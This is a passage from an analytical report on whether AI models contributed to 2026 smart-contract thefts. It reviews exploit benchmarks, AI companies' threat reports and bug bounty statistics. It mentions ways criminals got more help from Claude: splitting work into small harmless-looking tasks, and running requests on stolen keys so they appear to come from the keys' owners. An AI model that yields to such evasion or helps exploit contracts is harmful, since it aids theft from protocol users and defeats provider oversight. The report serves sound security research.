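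The cases closest to cryptocurrency are less relevant. Criminals used a key to an AI service, stolen from one victim, to probe a blockchain identity company and other targets. A Russian-speaking group automated the creation of verified accounts on exchanges and marketplaces. Anthropic's August 2025 threat report also included job fraud by North Koreans, which is more like the deception behind some of the largest thefts than the search for a code flaw. In a separate study of how attackers misuse its models, Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all of which fit categories that security specialists already used.

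Anthropic thinks the public worries too much about AI producing attacks on new flaws and too little about the rest of an attacker's work, such as studying targets, building tools and sorting stolen data. It also agrees with zkSecurity that cheaper attacks make small targets worthwhile, but based on a different kind of evidence. Its report gives less support to the claim that the newest models were decisive. All the hacking cases involved Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, and the company found no malicious hacking on Fable, one of the three models named in Amador's interview.

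The report includes no smart contract case, but this is only modest evidence that thieves were not using Claude to find flaws. Anthropic chose cases that were notable or new, so it might have left out a theft of $200,000. It probably would have included a theft as large as Truebit's if it had known about it.

The company might easily not have known, because a thief looking for a flaw in a contract asks a model much the same questions as an auditor or a bounty hunter, and may be indistinguishable from them until the theft. Thieves also hide behind other people's accounts. The French-speaking activist ran a month-long campaign entirely on stolen keys, which made the requests appear to come from the keys' owners. An Iranian group got more help from Claude when it split its work into small, harmless-looking tasks. Anyone who runs a downloadable model on their own computer leaves no records with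 an AI company.

### Other reported uses of AI

Some reports of AI in cryptocurrency crime concern uses other than finding flaws. Claims Journal's *AI Fuels 440% Surge in Hackers Using Blockchains to Aid Attacks* (2026) reports that open-source AI has made it easier for hackers to hide malicious code on blockchains. These hackers use the blockchain for storage and don't need to rob any protocol on it.

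Chainalysis itself suffered an intrusion in the autumn, which it blamed on "offensive agentic" techniques in a warning to customers, as Muncaster (2026) reported in *Chainalysis Warns Customers After “Offensive Agentic” Security Incident*. A victim can sometimes recognise an AI agent from records of its activity, especially if the intruder tries many approaches faster than a person could type, so this is better evidence than an outsider's guess about a theft. But Chainalysis, like Binance, has some reason to describe its attacker as advanced, and the intruder attacked a company's systems rather than searching for flaws in a smart contract.

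### What would count as proof

Four kinds of evidence could show that a thief found a flaw with AI:

- **A seized device or account** could contain the thief's requests and the model's answers, with dates. This would be the best evidence, but police usually have to identify and catch the thief first.
- **An AI company's logs** could show the same thing without an arrest, if the company can match a conversation to the contract that somebody later robbed.
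- **A confession** could explain how much the model contributed, though a thief might exaggerate its role to appear less responsible, or play it down to appear more skilled.
- **Distinctive code** in the attack could suggest that a model wrote it. This is the weakest of the four, because people copy code from models and models learn from code that people wrote.

Investigators already have some access to suspects' conversations with AI models. According to TechRadar's *FBI agent accused of stealing $1 million in crypto*, prosecutors have accused a former FBI supervisor of stealing $1 million in cryptocurrency, and the supervisor had allegedly asked ChatGPT for advice on leaving the country. The alleged theft involved memorized recovery phrases, the lists of words that restore access to a wallet, so AI was not needed to find a flaw.

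Anthropic's reports have made the second kind public for other sorts of hacking. The fourth is easy to overrate. For example, the Truebit thief's program contained a function named "Attack", according to Rekt, but that name might have come from a model, a student or an experienced criminal.

Most evidence that a thief used AI would not show whether the thief needed it. Dated conversations with a model might show this too, for example if someone who knew little about smart contracts asked the model to explain each step.

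### How much to infer from silence or a pattern

A lack of public proof is weak evidence against AI use in these smaller thefts, as it was in the largest ones, even though there were many more small thefts. TRM Labs counted 125 smart contract exploits in the first half of 2026. If thieves used AI to find the flaw in half of them, and each of those cases had a 2 percent chance of producing public proof within a year, there would still be about a 28 percent chance that none did.

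The patterns are weak evidence because they fit too many explanations. Suppose an investigator starts by assuming a 50 percent chance that the Truebit thief used AI. If 90 percent of thieves with AI would leave a trail like that one, and 60 percent of skilled thieves without AI would too, the trail raises the probability to only 60 percent. To raise it to 90 percent, the trail would have to be nine times as likely with AI as without.

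If one thief exploited unrelated flaws in many different types of protocol within a few days, with an attack tailored to each, that would be stronger evidence of AI use, because a lone specialist could hardly do it. The two Aztec Connect thefts would be weak evidence of this kind if the same person carried out both. The Truebit thief's address is linked to two thefts in twelve days, which a capable person could manage alone.

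## Controlled experiments: how well AI agents find and exploit contract flaws

A theft rarely reveals how the thief found the flaw, but researchers can give an AI model a flawed contract and watch what it does. Several groups have done this since late 2025, and the models' scores for stealing from contracts in simulation range from 0 to 100 percent. Much of that range comes from differences in how much help the models had, which cases the researchers chose and how recent the models were.

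### How the tests work

Most tests use a contract that a thief has already robbed. The researchers make a private copy of the blockchain as it stood just before the theft, with the same contracts, balances and prices. The AI agent works on this copy, so it cannot take real money. The researchers must also block its access to later records, which show what the real thief did.

Researchers score the result in three ways. For detection, the agent lists the flaws it finds, and the researchers compare its list with the flaws they already know about. An agent that names six of ten known flaws scores 60 percent, however many false alarms it raises. For exploitation, the agent has to take money from the contract on the copy, and a program checks whether the agent's balance has gone up. For repair, the agent rewrites the contract. The researchers then replay the theft, which must now fail, and some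 ordinary customers' transactions, which must still work.

An agent's score depends heavily on how many attempts it gets. An agent with a 20 percent chance of success on each attempt has about an 83 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight independent attempts. Counting the best of eight is reasonable because thieves can try as often as they like, but that score is not comparable with one from a single attempt.

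### What the $1.22 paid for

The most widely quoted number in this field comes from a study Anthropic published in late 2025. Its researchers built a test, SCONE-bench, from 405 contracts that thieves had robbed between 2020 and 2025, leaving out thefts that relied on stolen keys or deception. They gave ten models up to eight attempts at each contract, with an hour per attempt. Together, the models exploited 207 contracts (51 percent) and took $550.1 million in simulated money.

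The models might have read about many of these thefts in training, so the researchers looked separately at 34 contracts that were robbed after the models' training data ended. Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 together exploited 19 of them (56 percent), worth up to $4.6 million. Models from a year earlier had exploited 2 percent, worth about $5,000. Two of the 19 contracts accounted for 92 percent of the money, so the dollar total depends heavily on which contracts were in the sample.

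The $1.22 comes from a second experiment, in which the researchers looked for flaws that nobody had reported. They selected 2,849 contracts from the more than nine million launched on the Binance Smart Chain blockchain between April and October 2025. All were tokens with published code and at least $1,000 available for trading. Running GPT-5 once on each contract cost $3,476, an average of $1.22 per contract.

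The $1.22 is therefore the average fee for one attempt at one contract, and nearly all of the attempts found nothing. GPT-5 found two exploitable contracts, so each cost an average of $1,738 to find, over 1,400 times the quoted figure. They yielded an average of $1,847 each, a profit of $109 before labor costs. Anthropic also describes $1.22 as the cost of scanning a contract exhaustively, which is too strong because one attempt by one model cannot show that a contract has no other flaws.

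The search would also have lost money if GPT-5 had missed either flaw, since one was worth about $2,500 and the other about $1,200. But across four generations of Claude models, the amount of text a model had to process and write for a successful exploit fell by 70 percent. A similar fall in the cost of the whole search would cut the cost of finding each flaw to about $520. This supports zkSecurity's argument that cheaper attempts make small targets worthwhile, although the effect was barely visible in October 2025.

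### EVMbench and a test on newer thefts

OpenAI, the investment firm Paradigm and the security firm OtterSec released the benchmark EVMbench in February 2026. It contained 120 serious flaws from 40 audits, most of them public competitions. Auditors had found these flaws, and many may never have led to a theft.

Claude Opus 4.6 had the best detection score, 45.6 percent, according to The Decoder's *New benchmark shows AI agents can exploit most smart contract vulnerabilities*. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-Codex repaired 41.5 percent of the flaws it was tested on and exploited 72.2 percent. OpenAI's *Introducing EVMbench* (2026) now gives slightly different figures, listing 117 flaws and an exploitation score of 71.0 percent for GPT-5.3-Codex. GPT-5, which is about six months older, scored 33.3 percent on exploitation.

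The exploitation test used 24 selected flaws, far fewer than the detection test, and ran on a new, otherwise empty blockchain. OpenAI acknowledges that widely used contracts receive much more scrutiny than the ones in the test and may be harder to exploit.

In March 2026, Peng, Wu and Zhou repeated the test in *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* with 26 combinations of models, settings and agent software. Their best detection score was similar, at 47.5 percent, but their best exploitation score was only 61.1 percent, from a different model, Claude Sonnet 4.6. Changing only the agent software moved a model's detection score by up to five percentage points.

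They then collected 22 real thefts that happened after the release of every model they tested. Opus 4.6 found the flaw in 13 of the 20 cases they could grade, or 65 percent. To test exploitation, they gave five agents up to six hours on each of the 22 thefts. No agent made a profit in any of the 110 attempts.

Bad luck is unlikely to explain that zero. If each attempt had an independent 3 percent chance of success, 110 straight failures would happen only about 3.5 percent of the time. The attempts were not independent, since five agents worked on the same 22 cases, but the result still suggests that these agents had very little chance of success under those conditions.

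All or nearly all of the agents found the flaw in six of the thefts, typically where the error was in a single function. None of them found it in four others. The harder cases tended to involve several contracts, or assumptions that one protocol made about another.

### CyberChainBench

A larger test, *CyberChainBench* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), followed in June. It used 541 past thefts from nine blockchains to test how well AI agents detect, exploit and repair contract flaws. GPT-5.5 had the best headline scores, with 37.5 percent for detection, 43.7 percent for exploitation and 23.4 percent for repair.

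These scores are not directly comparable with EVMbench's. To get credit for detection, the agent had to name both the type of flaw and the function that contained it. For exploitation, the researchers gave the agent this information and measured how much of the real thief's profit it could take.

The repair test had only 94 cases, because developers cannot replace most contracts and some others lacked the records needed to check a repair. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro blocked the theft in 98.9 percent of them, but it did so mostly by blocking everyone, and the contract still worked for ordinary customers in only 1.1 percent. Repair scores are low partly because a defender also has to keep the contract usable.

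The results for older models matter more for Amador's claim than the top scores do. GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, scored 17.5 percent on exploitation, and Opus 4.6, from February, scored 37.4 percent. GPT-5.4 scored 43.3 percent, almost the same as GPT-5.5, one of the three models Amador named in his interview. Most of the improvement on this test therefore came before the named models, and thieves in April already had access to models nearly as capable. GPT-5.5 took more than twice as much simulated money as GPT-5.4, $57.4 million against $25.3 million, but since their average scores were so close, the difference probably came from a few very large cases.

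Cheap models did well too. DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, scored 36.6 percent on exploitation at $0.37 per case, while Claude Opus 4.7 scored 42.3 percent at $4.45. The commercial models' scores may overstate what an ordinary customer could do, because Huang and colleagues had special access with safety filters switched off where possible.

In the CyberChainBench test, GPT-5.5's exploitation attempts cost $2.39 each, or about $480 for all 200 cases, and took $57.4 million, roughly $120,000 for every dollar spent. In Anthropic's search of contracts with no known flaws, GPT-5 made $1.06 for every dollar spent. GPT-5.5 was a better model, but most of the gap must come from the choice of cases. Every CyberChainBench contract had a flaw and had held money worth stealing, and the agent was told where to look.

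### Whether finding or exploiting is harder

EVMbench concluded that "discovery, not repair or transaction construction, is the primary bottleneck". Its best evidence came from giving the agent hints. When GPT-5.2 was told how the flaw worked, its exploitation score rose from 62.5 to 76.4 percent, and further hints raised it to 95.8 percent. On repair, it scored 90.2 percent when told which mechanism was broken.

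*Re-Evaluating EVMBench* reached the opposite conclusion. The best agent it tested found 65 percent of the flaws behind real thefts, but no agent could exploit any of them.

Both conclusions depend on how the researchers set up the two tasks. Finding flaws was harder in EVMbench, where an agent had to search a large body of code for every serious flaw and sometimes stopped after the first. In the newer test, each contract had exactly one flaw. Exploiting flaws was easier in EVMbench, where the agent worked on a clean blockchain. In the newer test, it had to gather information from a copy of the live blockchain, obtain the tokens it needed and finish with a profit.

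In *Can AI agents actually pull off DeFi exploits?*, Park and Gleason of the venture capital firm a16z crypto also found that exploiting a flaw was harder than finding one, at least for thefts that rely on manipulating a price. They tested GPT-5.4 on twenty past thefts of this type. It succeeded in ten at first, but they discovered that it had been looking up the real thefts. Once they cut off that information, it succeeded in two. With written guidance based on the same twenty thefts, it succeeded in fourteen.

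In every failed case, the agent had correctly identified the flaw, though the researchers had told it which contract to examine and that the flaw involved price manipulation. Sometimes the agent worked out the right approach but underestimated how much it would earn and gave up. It persisted longer and succeeded more often when the researchers lowered the minimum profit from $10,000 to $100. A person working with the agent might easily have corrected such underestimates.

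Anthropic's earlier result also makes the score of zero look less general. Opus 4.5, which is older than any of the Claude models in the 110 failed attempts, had exploited 13 of 20 recent contracts on SCONE-bench. There it received the contract's code and other useful information at the start, along with a large supply of simulated currency and up to eight attempts. The two tests also used different cases, but the contrast suggests that the zero reflects the test conditions at least as much as the models' limits.

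Newer models have since beaten that result. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) updated SCONE-bench in May with twelve thefts reported after January 1, 2026. Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had not released to the public, found and exploited the flaws in all twelve cases. It took $35 million in simulated money, about 75 percent more than the next-best model. The sample is small, and the researchers work for Anthropic.

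| Test (2026) | Conditions for exploitation | Best detection score | Best exploitation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| EVMbench, February | Selected flaws on a clean blockchain | 45.6% | 72.2% |
| *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, March, same flaws | Selected flaws on a clean blockchain | 47.5% | 61.1% |
| *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, March, new thefts | Copy of the live blockchain, no hints | 65% | 0% |
| Park and Gleason, April | Price manipulation only, later records blocked | Not scored | 10%, or 70% with guidance |
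| SCONE-bench update, May | Twelve recent thefts, up to eight attempts | Not scored | 100% |
| CyberChainBench, June | Agent told the type and location of the flaw | 37.5% | 43.7% |

How well AI agents find and exploit contract flaws probably depends on the flaw. If a developer forgot to restrict who can withdraw funds, exploiting the mistake takes little work once somebody notices it. A price that looks easy to manipulate is harder to exploit, because the thief still has to find a way to manipulate it that earns more than it costs.

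A real thief also has to choose where to look. Of these tests, only Anthropic's search of 2,849 contracts measured this step, and GPT-5 made about 1,400 attempts for each flaw it found. In that sense, EVMbench may be right that discovery is the bottleneck, though its own test gave the agent code known to be flawed.

### Memorized thefts, disputed flaws and false alarms

A model trained on an account of a theft can recognize the flaw without being able to find a similar one in new code. About 36 of EVMbench's 40 audits are from before August 2025. OpenZeppelin (2026) noted in a review of the test that the leading models' training data ended between May and August 2025. That training data probably included many of the audit reports.

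Memorization seems to help models more with detection than with exploitation. Huang and colleagues found that detection scores were 12 to 16 points lower on thefts from 2025 onward than on earlier ones, while exploitation scores were only 2 to 6 points lower. Opus 4.7's detection score, for example, fell from 36.3 to 20.9 percent, and its exploitation score from 44.9 to 38.8 percent. Huang and colleagues assumed that no model had seen anything from 2025, which conflicts with OpenZeppelin's dates, so some of the later thefts may also have been familiar. On SCONE-bench, models exploited 51 percent of all cases and 56 percent of those from after their training data ended, so there was no drop. Memorization therefore inflates some scores, but it cannot account for most of the models' ability to exploit flaws.

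Some of the flaws in EVMbench may not be real. OpenZeppelin examined part of the collection and judged that at least four flaws labelled "high severity" could not be exploited in practice. An agent that correctly ignored them would lose marks. Four out of 120 is about 3 percent, which could change the order of closely ranked models but not the overall results. OpenZeppelin has a commercial interest because it is developing its own AI tools, but it published technical reasons for each of the four, which anyone can check.

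False alarms are a bigger problem for anyone who wants to use these agents. *Demystifying Agent Skills for Smart Contract Auditing* (Gao, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on EVMbench's detection task and counted everything they reported. GPT-5.5 found 79 of the 120 known flaws (65.8 percent), and Opus 4.8 found 62 (51.7 percent). Both models are named in Amador's interview, and both beat the best score from February. But 71 percent of GPT-5.5's 274 reports and 80 percent of Opus 4.8's 308 reports matched no known flaw, which is about five or six unmatched reports per audit. Some of these may describe real flaws that the human reviewers missed.

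False alarms are a bigger problem for defenders than for thieves. A thief can test a suspected flaw on a copy of the blockchain and ignore it if the test yields no money. Defenders can run the same test, and Park and Gleason say that agents can already do it in simple cases. But if the agent fails to exploit the flaw, the contract may still be unsafe because somebody more skilled might succeed, so a person has to review the suspected flaws that the agent couldn't exploit.

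Gao and colleagues also gave the models access to 83 sets of written instructions for auditing contracts. GPT-5.5 used them in every audit and raised its score to 97 flaws, or 80.8 percent. Opus 4.8 never opened them, but its score moved from 62 to 64, so a change of that size can occur by chance. GPT-5.5's gain of 18 flaws is too large to attribute to chance.

Cecuro, which makes an AI agent for finding contract flaws, measured an even larger effect. Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports that on 90 exploited contracts, Cecuro's agent found two to three times as many flaws as a general-purpose agent using the same underlying model. Cecuro was testing its own product, so the 92 percent detection rate deserves some scepticism, but the direction of the effect agrees with the other studies. Most published scores come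 from agents with little specialist preparation, and an expert auditor or thief who builds good tools around the same model should do better.

### Models of late 2026

The models that failed all 110 attempts in March are now several generations old. AI companies have published many security results for their successors, but most concern browsers, operating systems and company networks. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 in July, for example, it listed five capability tests, none of them on smart contracts.

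Those tests are still relevant to the dispute over finding and exploiting flaws because they suggest that improvement in one skill does not guarantee equal improvement in the other. Opus 5 was better than earlier Opus models at identifying flaws but remained far behind the more specialized Mythos 5 at exploiting them. The later Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across Anthropic's internal security tests.

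OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra followed in September. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), it was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, meaning that with suitable tools it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model scored 100 percent on ExploitBench, a test based on 41 past flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. When Cheng and colleagues ran that test in May, Mythos Preview gained full control of the program in 21 of the 41 cases, and no other model did so in any of them under the same conditions.

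Real systems are still harder than benchmarks. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes an outside test on real software and hardware in which the model found and exploited several previously unknown flaws. However, it failed to solve most of the medium and hard challenges and any in the top category.

Government tests show the same progress. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models expert-level security tasks, and Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports average pass rates of 71.4 percent for GPT-5.5, 68.6 percent for Mythos Preview and 52.4 percent for GPT-5.4. A joint assessment by AISI and its US counterpart, CAISI, found that Moonshot's Kimi K3, a Chinese model due for open release in July, was significantly weaker than the leading models.

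General security scores are an imperfect guide to how well models exploit smart contracts. GPT-5.5 beat GPT-5.4 by 19 points on the UK tasks but by less than one point on exploitation in CyberChainBench. The latest models are very probably better at exploiting contracts than those of early 2026, since much of the skill is the same, but a browser test doesn't measure how much better. These models appeared after Amador's interview, so they could have contributed only to later thefts.

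### From capability to cause

The experiments make it plausible that AI contributed to the rise in contract exploits. By late 2025, models could exploit many flawed contracts on their own, and by the spring of 2026 they were considerably better at it. But the tests measure what an agent can do when a researcher gives it a contract, which isn't enough to establish that AI caused actual thefts.

In tests by Cheng and colleagues, only Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 could exploit Truebit's contract, and both came out in April, three months after the Truebit theft. The Claude models they tested that were available in January failed in eight attempts. The thief could have used another company's model, made many more attempts or combined a model with personal expertise. But the results make it less likely that somebody without much skill simply asked Claude to carry out the theft.

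The benchmarks also contain evidence that thieves can steal without AI. SCONE-bench and CyberChainBench consist of flaws that real thieves exploited, in many cases years before any model could have helped. If a model reproduces one of these thefts, it shows that AI could have carried it out, but that doesn't mean the thief needed AI.

The same problem arises with the two new flaws from October 2025. Four days after the agents found one of them, a real attacker independently exploited it and took about $1,000. A white-hat hacker found the other and returned the money to its owners. The experiment doesn't show whether either of them used AI. It may be that people could find both flaws without it, or that attackers and rescuers were already using it in the autumn of 2025.

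Real thefts have also grown far more slowly than the models' scores. On the recent SCONE-bench cases, simulated revenue rose about 900-fold in a year. TRM Labs counted about 2.5 times as many real hacks in the first half of 2026 as in the first half of 2025, and losses from flawed contracts show no sharp rise. Thieves may have been slow to adopt the models, but the amount of money in flawed contracts also limits what they can steal, however capable the model. Anthropic found that the revenue from an exploit depended mainly on how much money the contract held, and hardly at all on how complex its code was.

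None of these tests covers operational compromises, which account for most of the money stolen in 2026. Even for contract exploits, a high score gives only an upper limit on how many thefts AI caused. Suppose thieves rob 100 contracts and an agent could have exploited 60 of them. If the thieves used AI on 20 of those 60 and would have robbed 15 of the 20 without it, AI caused five thefts. The agent's score would be 60 percent whether AI caused five of the thefts or all 60.

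## Bug reports and audits: what defenders saw

Honest researchers use much the same models as thieves but report the flaws they find. If AI made flaws easier to find in 2026, bug bounty platforms should have received more reports, and the number did more than double within a year. But at Immunefi, the platform that matters most for DeFi, the number of real flaws reported and the money paid for them seem to have grown far less.

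### More reports since February

HackenProof, a bug bounty platform for cryptocurrency projects, received about 6,100 reports a month in the third quarter of 2026, 2.4 times as many as in December 2025. Immunefi's reports rose 136 percent over nine months. HackerOne, a much larger platform with few cryptocurrency customers, had its busiest quarter on record. *Navigating the AI Wave* (Lee, 2026) states that HackerOne's third-quarter reports were up 22 percent from the second quarter and 130 percent from a year earlier.

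These increases are almost the same size, although the platforms serve different industries. A batch of badly written contracts might have raised the numbers at Immunefi and HackenProof but would hardly have affected HackerOne, whereas better AI tools would have affected all three.

Lee, who runs operations at HackerOne, dates the change to February 2026, when more advanced models and tools came out. HackerOne calls January the last month of "human-only" reports, which cannot be literally true. Daniel Stenberg, the creator of the open-source tool curl, ended its bug bounty that same month because people were submitting "AI slop", according to Dataconomy's *AI flood drives surge in bogus crypto bug bounty reports* (2026). The reports probably went from a nuisance for a few projects to a problem for everyone in February.

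All three models Amador named in his interview were released after that date, but the timing still fits the broader claim that a new generation of models changed things. TRM Labs' count of hacks also rose in the second quarter, although it had already doubled by the first quarter.

Some programs had much larger increases. Elastic, a software company, received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, according to its *Agents vs. agents*. That is at least four times its average rate over those two years. Lee says programs that cover open-source code get especially many reports because many researchers run AI scanners on the same files. Most DeFi code is equally easy to scan.

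More people are also looking for bugs. Immunefi reported roughly 60,000 registered researchers in its study of critical flaws and had over 92,000 by June. AI may have drawn in many of the newcomers by letting them search code they could not have read unaided, but part of the rise in reports comes from having more researchers rather than more productive ones.

### How many of the reports were real

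Immunefi paid researchers about $13.45 million for 837 valid bugs in the first half of 2026, The Block reported. That is an average of about $16,000 per bug and 140 bugs a month.

A rate of 140 reports a month does not seem unusual for Immunefi, which counted 7,695 confirmed bug bounty reports from 2021 to early 2026, or roughly 125 a month. The platform was smaller in its first years, so the rate just before the new models may have been at least as high as in 2026.

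Immunefi's payments in 2026 were also close to their long-run average. It had paid a total of $140.8 million by the end of June, or about $2.1 million a month since the start of 2021. It paid about $2.2 million a month in the first half of 2026 and $2.32 million in July, according to The Block. Payments are an imperfect measure, since one $10 million reward can distort a year's total and rewards tied to the money at risk shrink when asset prices fall. But if researchers had suddenly begun to find twice as many critical flaws, Immunefi's payments should have risen noticeably.

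Valid reports may have picked up later. The Block reported that confirmed and paid reports increased 18 percent in July. Immunefi's count of "threats prevented" rose by the same proportion, from 317 in June to 374, so the two figures probably come from the same series. That series is hard to reconcile with the half-year total of 837 valid bugs, because May's 339 and June's 317 would leave only about 45 a month for January to April. "Threats prevented" probably has a looser definition than "valid bugs".

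At least three explanations could account for a flood of reports but only a modest rise in valid ones. The models may mostly produce false alarms, as they did in the benchmark tests. They may find real flaws that somebody else has already reported. Or protocol teams may be running the same models before launch, leaving fewer flaws for outsiders to find. In that last case security would have improved, but the platforms' statistics would look much as they would if the models were failing to find real flaws.

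If ten people independently find the same flaw in a week, that suggests a thief with the same tools could find it too. Duplicate reports are therefore informative, even though a team usually pays only for the first and gains nothing from the tenth. If platforms published how many researchers report each critical flaw, and how many days apart, those figures would be a better measure of how easy flaws have become to find than the total number of reports.

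None of the three platforms publishes a full breakdown into valid reports, duplicates and spam. Dataconomy reported that HackerOne received 85,000 valid reports in 2025, only 7 percent more than the year before. Lee says the proportion of useful reports is now improving but gives no figure.

### Four disclosed for every one exploited

Immunefi estimates that researchers have reported 3.9 critical flaws in live cryptocurrency code for each one that thieves have exploited, based on 1,238 reported flaws and about 320 exploited ones. The table shows how Immunefi arrived at 1,238.

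| Platform | Critical flaws | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Immunefi | 1,143 | Its own confirmed reports, 2021 to early 2026 |
| HackenProof | 79 | Payouts by 16 programs, as if every dollar had gone on minimum rewards for critical flaws |
| Cantina | 13 | Its public leaderboard |
| HackerOne | 3 | Programs now live; all three flaws were Coinbase's |
| Sherlock | 0 | No published data, and no sign of the $500,000 insurance payout a critical flaw would trigger |

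The figure of 79 is meant to be generous to HackenProof, but HackenProof advertises more than 1,100 critical vulnerabilities. Its count appears to include websites, apps and other systems as well as contracts, so both numbers could be right. If all 1,100 were in contracts or blockchains, the ratio would be about 7 to 1 and Immunefi's share of disclosures would fall from 92 percent to about half.

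The estimate also omits flaws that researchers reported directly to a protocol and flaws that a team found and quietly fixed. Counting them would raise the ratio. HackerOne's closed programs are missing too, because their records aren't public.

Adding any thefts missing from the list would lower the ratio. The 320 exploits took about $6.75 billion, or $21 million each, so the list must consist largely of big thefts. The 125 smart contract exploits that TRM Labs counted in the first half of 2026 averaged less than $1.7 million. A flaw can be critical even in a contract that holds very little, so a fair ratio would have to include small thefts as well as small disclosures.

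About 14.9 percent of the valid reports in Immunefi's older data concerned critical flaws in contracts or blockchains. If the same share held for the 837 valid bugs from the first half of 2026, about 125 of them were critical. This rough estimate equals TRM Labs' count of contract exploits, which would mean one critical bug was reported for each exploit.

This does not show that attackers have caught up, because the 4 to 1 ratio is based on a much narrower list of thefts. But the long-run ratio is a five-year average, and most of its data predate the new models, so it doesn't show the current rate or whether things got worse in 2026.

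A yearly ratio of disclosures to exploits would be one of the best available tests of Amador's claim that AI helps attackers more than defenders. Disclosures and exploits should rise together if AI helped both sides equally, leaving the ratio about the same, but the ratio should fall if AI helped attackers more. Immunefi has the dates of its own reports and could publish the yearly figures.

Not every disclosure prevents a theft. Beyer cites a study by Perez and Livshits of 23,327 contracts that six automated tools had flagged as vulnerable. Thieves had exploited fewer than 2 percent of them. Immunefi's researchers have to prove that a flaw is real, so their reports are much more reliable than a tool's warnings, but thieves might not have noticed some of the flaws for years.

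Critical flaws were common well before 2026. Immunefi advertises that 93.9 percent of bounty programs that run for five years or longer turn up a confirmed critical flaw. It says the data cover 593 programs from January 2021 to February 2026. Only programs already running by early 2021 could have lasted five years by the end of that period, so the percentage describes a small group. It still suggests that better search tools would have had many flaws to find.

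### What auditors find and what thieves use

Audits also show which flaws defenders find. Beyer, of the security firm Oak Security, collected 23,818 findings from audits published by 22 firms and compared them with 218 thefts recorded by Rekt. Both sets cover January 2022 to March 27, 2026. Beyer sorted the findings into about twenty categories, first by their titles, then by the surrounding text, and finally with a language model for serious findings that were still unclear.

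The study's first conclusion is that the findings have barely changed. Critical and high-severity flaws made up 16.8 percent of them in 2023, 16.0 percent in 2024 and 15.0 percent in 2025. Beyer says the share was between 15 and 17 percent in every complete year, but it was 22.7 percent in 2022, so it dropped in 2023 and then declined more slowly.

In the first quarter of 2026, the share of serious findings jumped to 22.2 percent. Firms tend to publish their minor findings later than their serious ones, which inflates the serious share in any recent period, so the jump is weak evidence of an effect from AI. The quarter's 1,755 findings amount to an annual rate of about 7,000, which is between the totals for 2024 and 2025. Auditors' published work therefore shows no sudden increase in flaws up to March, a month or two after reports to bounty platforms surged. But audits are published some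 time after the work is done, so a change in February might not have shown up yet.

Beyer also concludes that auditors' findings do not match what costs protocols the most money. Logic errors, poor code quality and missing input checks made up 37.6 percent of findings but 3.8 percent of losses. Stolen keys and deception were almost absent from the findings but caused 44 percent of losses.

That comparison exaggerates the mismatch because it measures findings by number and thefts by dollars stolen. The table also gives each category's share of the 218 thefts, calculated from Beyer's counts.

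| Cause | Share of audit findings | Share of thefts | Share of losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic errors | 14.6% | 17.0% | 3.8% |
| Access control | 9.8% | 13.8% | 12.8% |
| Price manipulation | 4.3% | 19.7% | 8.6% |
| Stolen private keys | Negligible | 20.6% | 24.4% |
| Phishing and other deception | Negligible | 5.5% | 19.5% |

Auditors look for logic errors and access control problems about as often as thieves exploit them, measured by number of thefts. They seem to underrate price manipulation, which caused one theft in five. In Park and Gleason's tests, AI agents often recognised this kind of flaw but failed to exploit it.

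Audit findings would differ from the causes of thefts even if audits were perfect. If auditors found every logic error and developers fixed them all, logic errors would be common in audit reports but never cause a theft. Beyer acknowledges that findings and thefts describe different populations, and concludes that audits work, but only within a narrow scope.

The third conclusion is that a few thefts cause most of the losses. Of the 218 thefts, the eight largest accounted for 50.6 percent of the money stolen and the twenty largest for 71.4 percent. A protocol that plans for an average theft will therefore be unprepared for the worst ones.

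Of the 218 thefts, 105 hit protocols with at least one public audit. Beyer classes nine of the twelve largest of these as outside the normal scope of an audit. Eight seems fairer, because the ninth must be the theft from Fei and Rari, which exploited reentrancy, a well-known type of code flaw. Audited protocols' share of thefts fell from 70 percent in 2023 to 29 percent in 2025, which might mean that thieves were turning to smaller, unaudited targets. However, Gattermayer and colleagues found public audits in half of their cases from January to June 2026.

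Immunefi argues that audits miss too much even within their scope. It reviewed 1,178 audits by leading firms, and at least half had found no critical or high-severity bugs, The Block reported. The audits found an average of 1.5 such bugs each, compared with an average of 6.2 across 58 of Immunefi's own audit competitions. Finding a critical bug cost $6,548 on average in a competition and about $66,000 in an audit.

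The tenfold difference should be treated with caution because Immunefi sells competitions and the two groups may have reviewed very different code. An audit of a small change to a mature contract, for example, ought to find nothing. Immunefi also puts the cost at $24.5 million when an attacker finds the bug first, but that is the average theft in its records, and most critical bugs would not have led to a theft that large.

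### Sorting the reports

With AI, writing a report takes almost no effort, but somebody still has to work out whether it is true. Daubois (2026) explains in *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* that ruling out a crash that cannot be reproduced takes as long as confirming a real bug. Suppose a team receives 50 reports a month, ten of them valid, and spends two hours on each report. It works 100 hours a month, or ten hours per real flaw. If reports rise to 120 and valid ones to twelve, it needs 240 hours a month, or 20 hours per real flaw.

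For a DeFi protocol, the delay may matter more than the cost. If a report of a critical flaw waits a week behind a hundred false alarms, a thief has another week to find the same flaw.

HackerOne responded by using AI agents to close spam, duplicates and reports that fall outside a program's rules. The agents now handle close to half of all reports. Lee says they match or beat human analysts on these simpler cases, and that a person reviews the decision if the researcher objects. In October, HackerOne moved about 2.4 times as many reports through its first review as a year earlier, and it validated 92 percent of new critical reports within 24 hours. HackerOne sells this service, but its figures suggest that sorting can keep up with the increase in reports.

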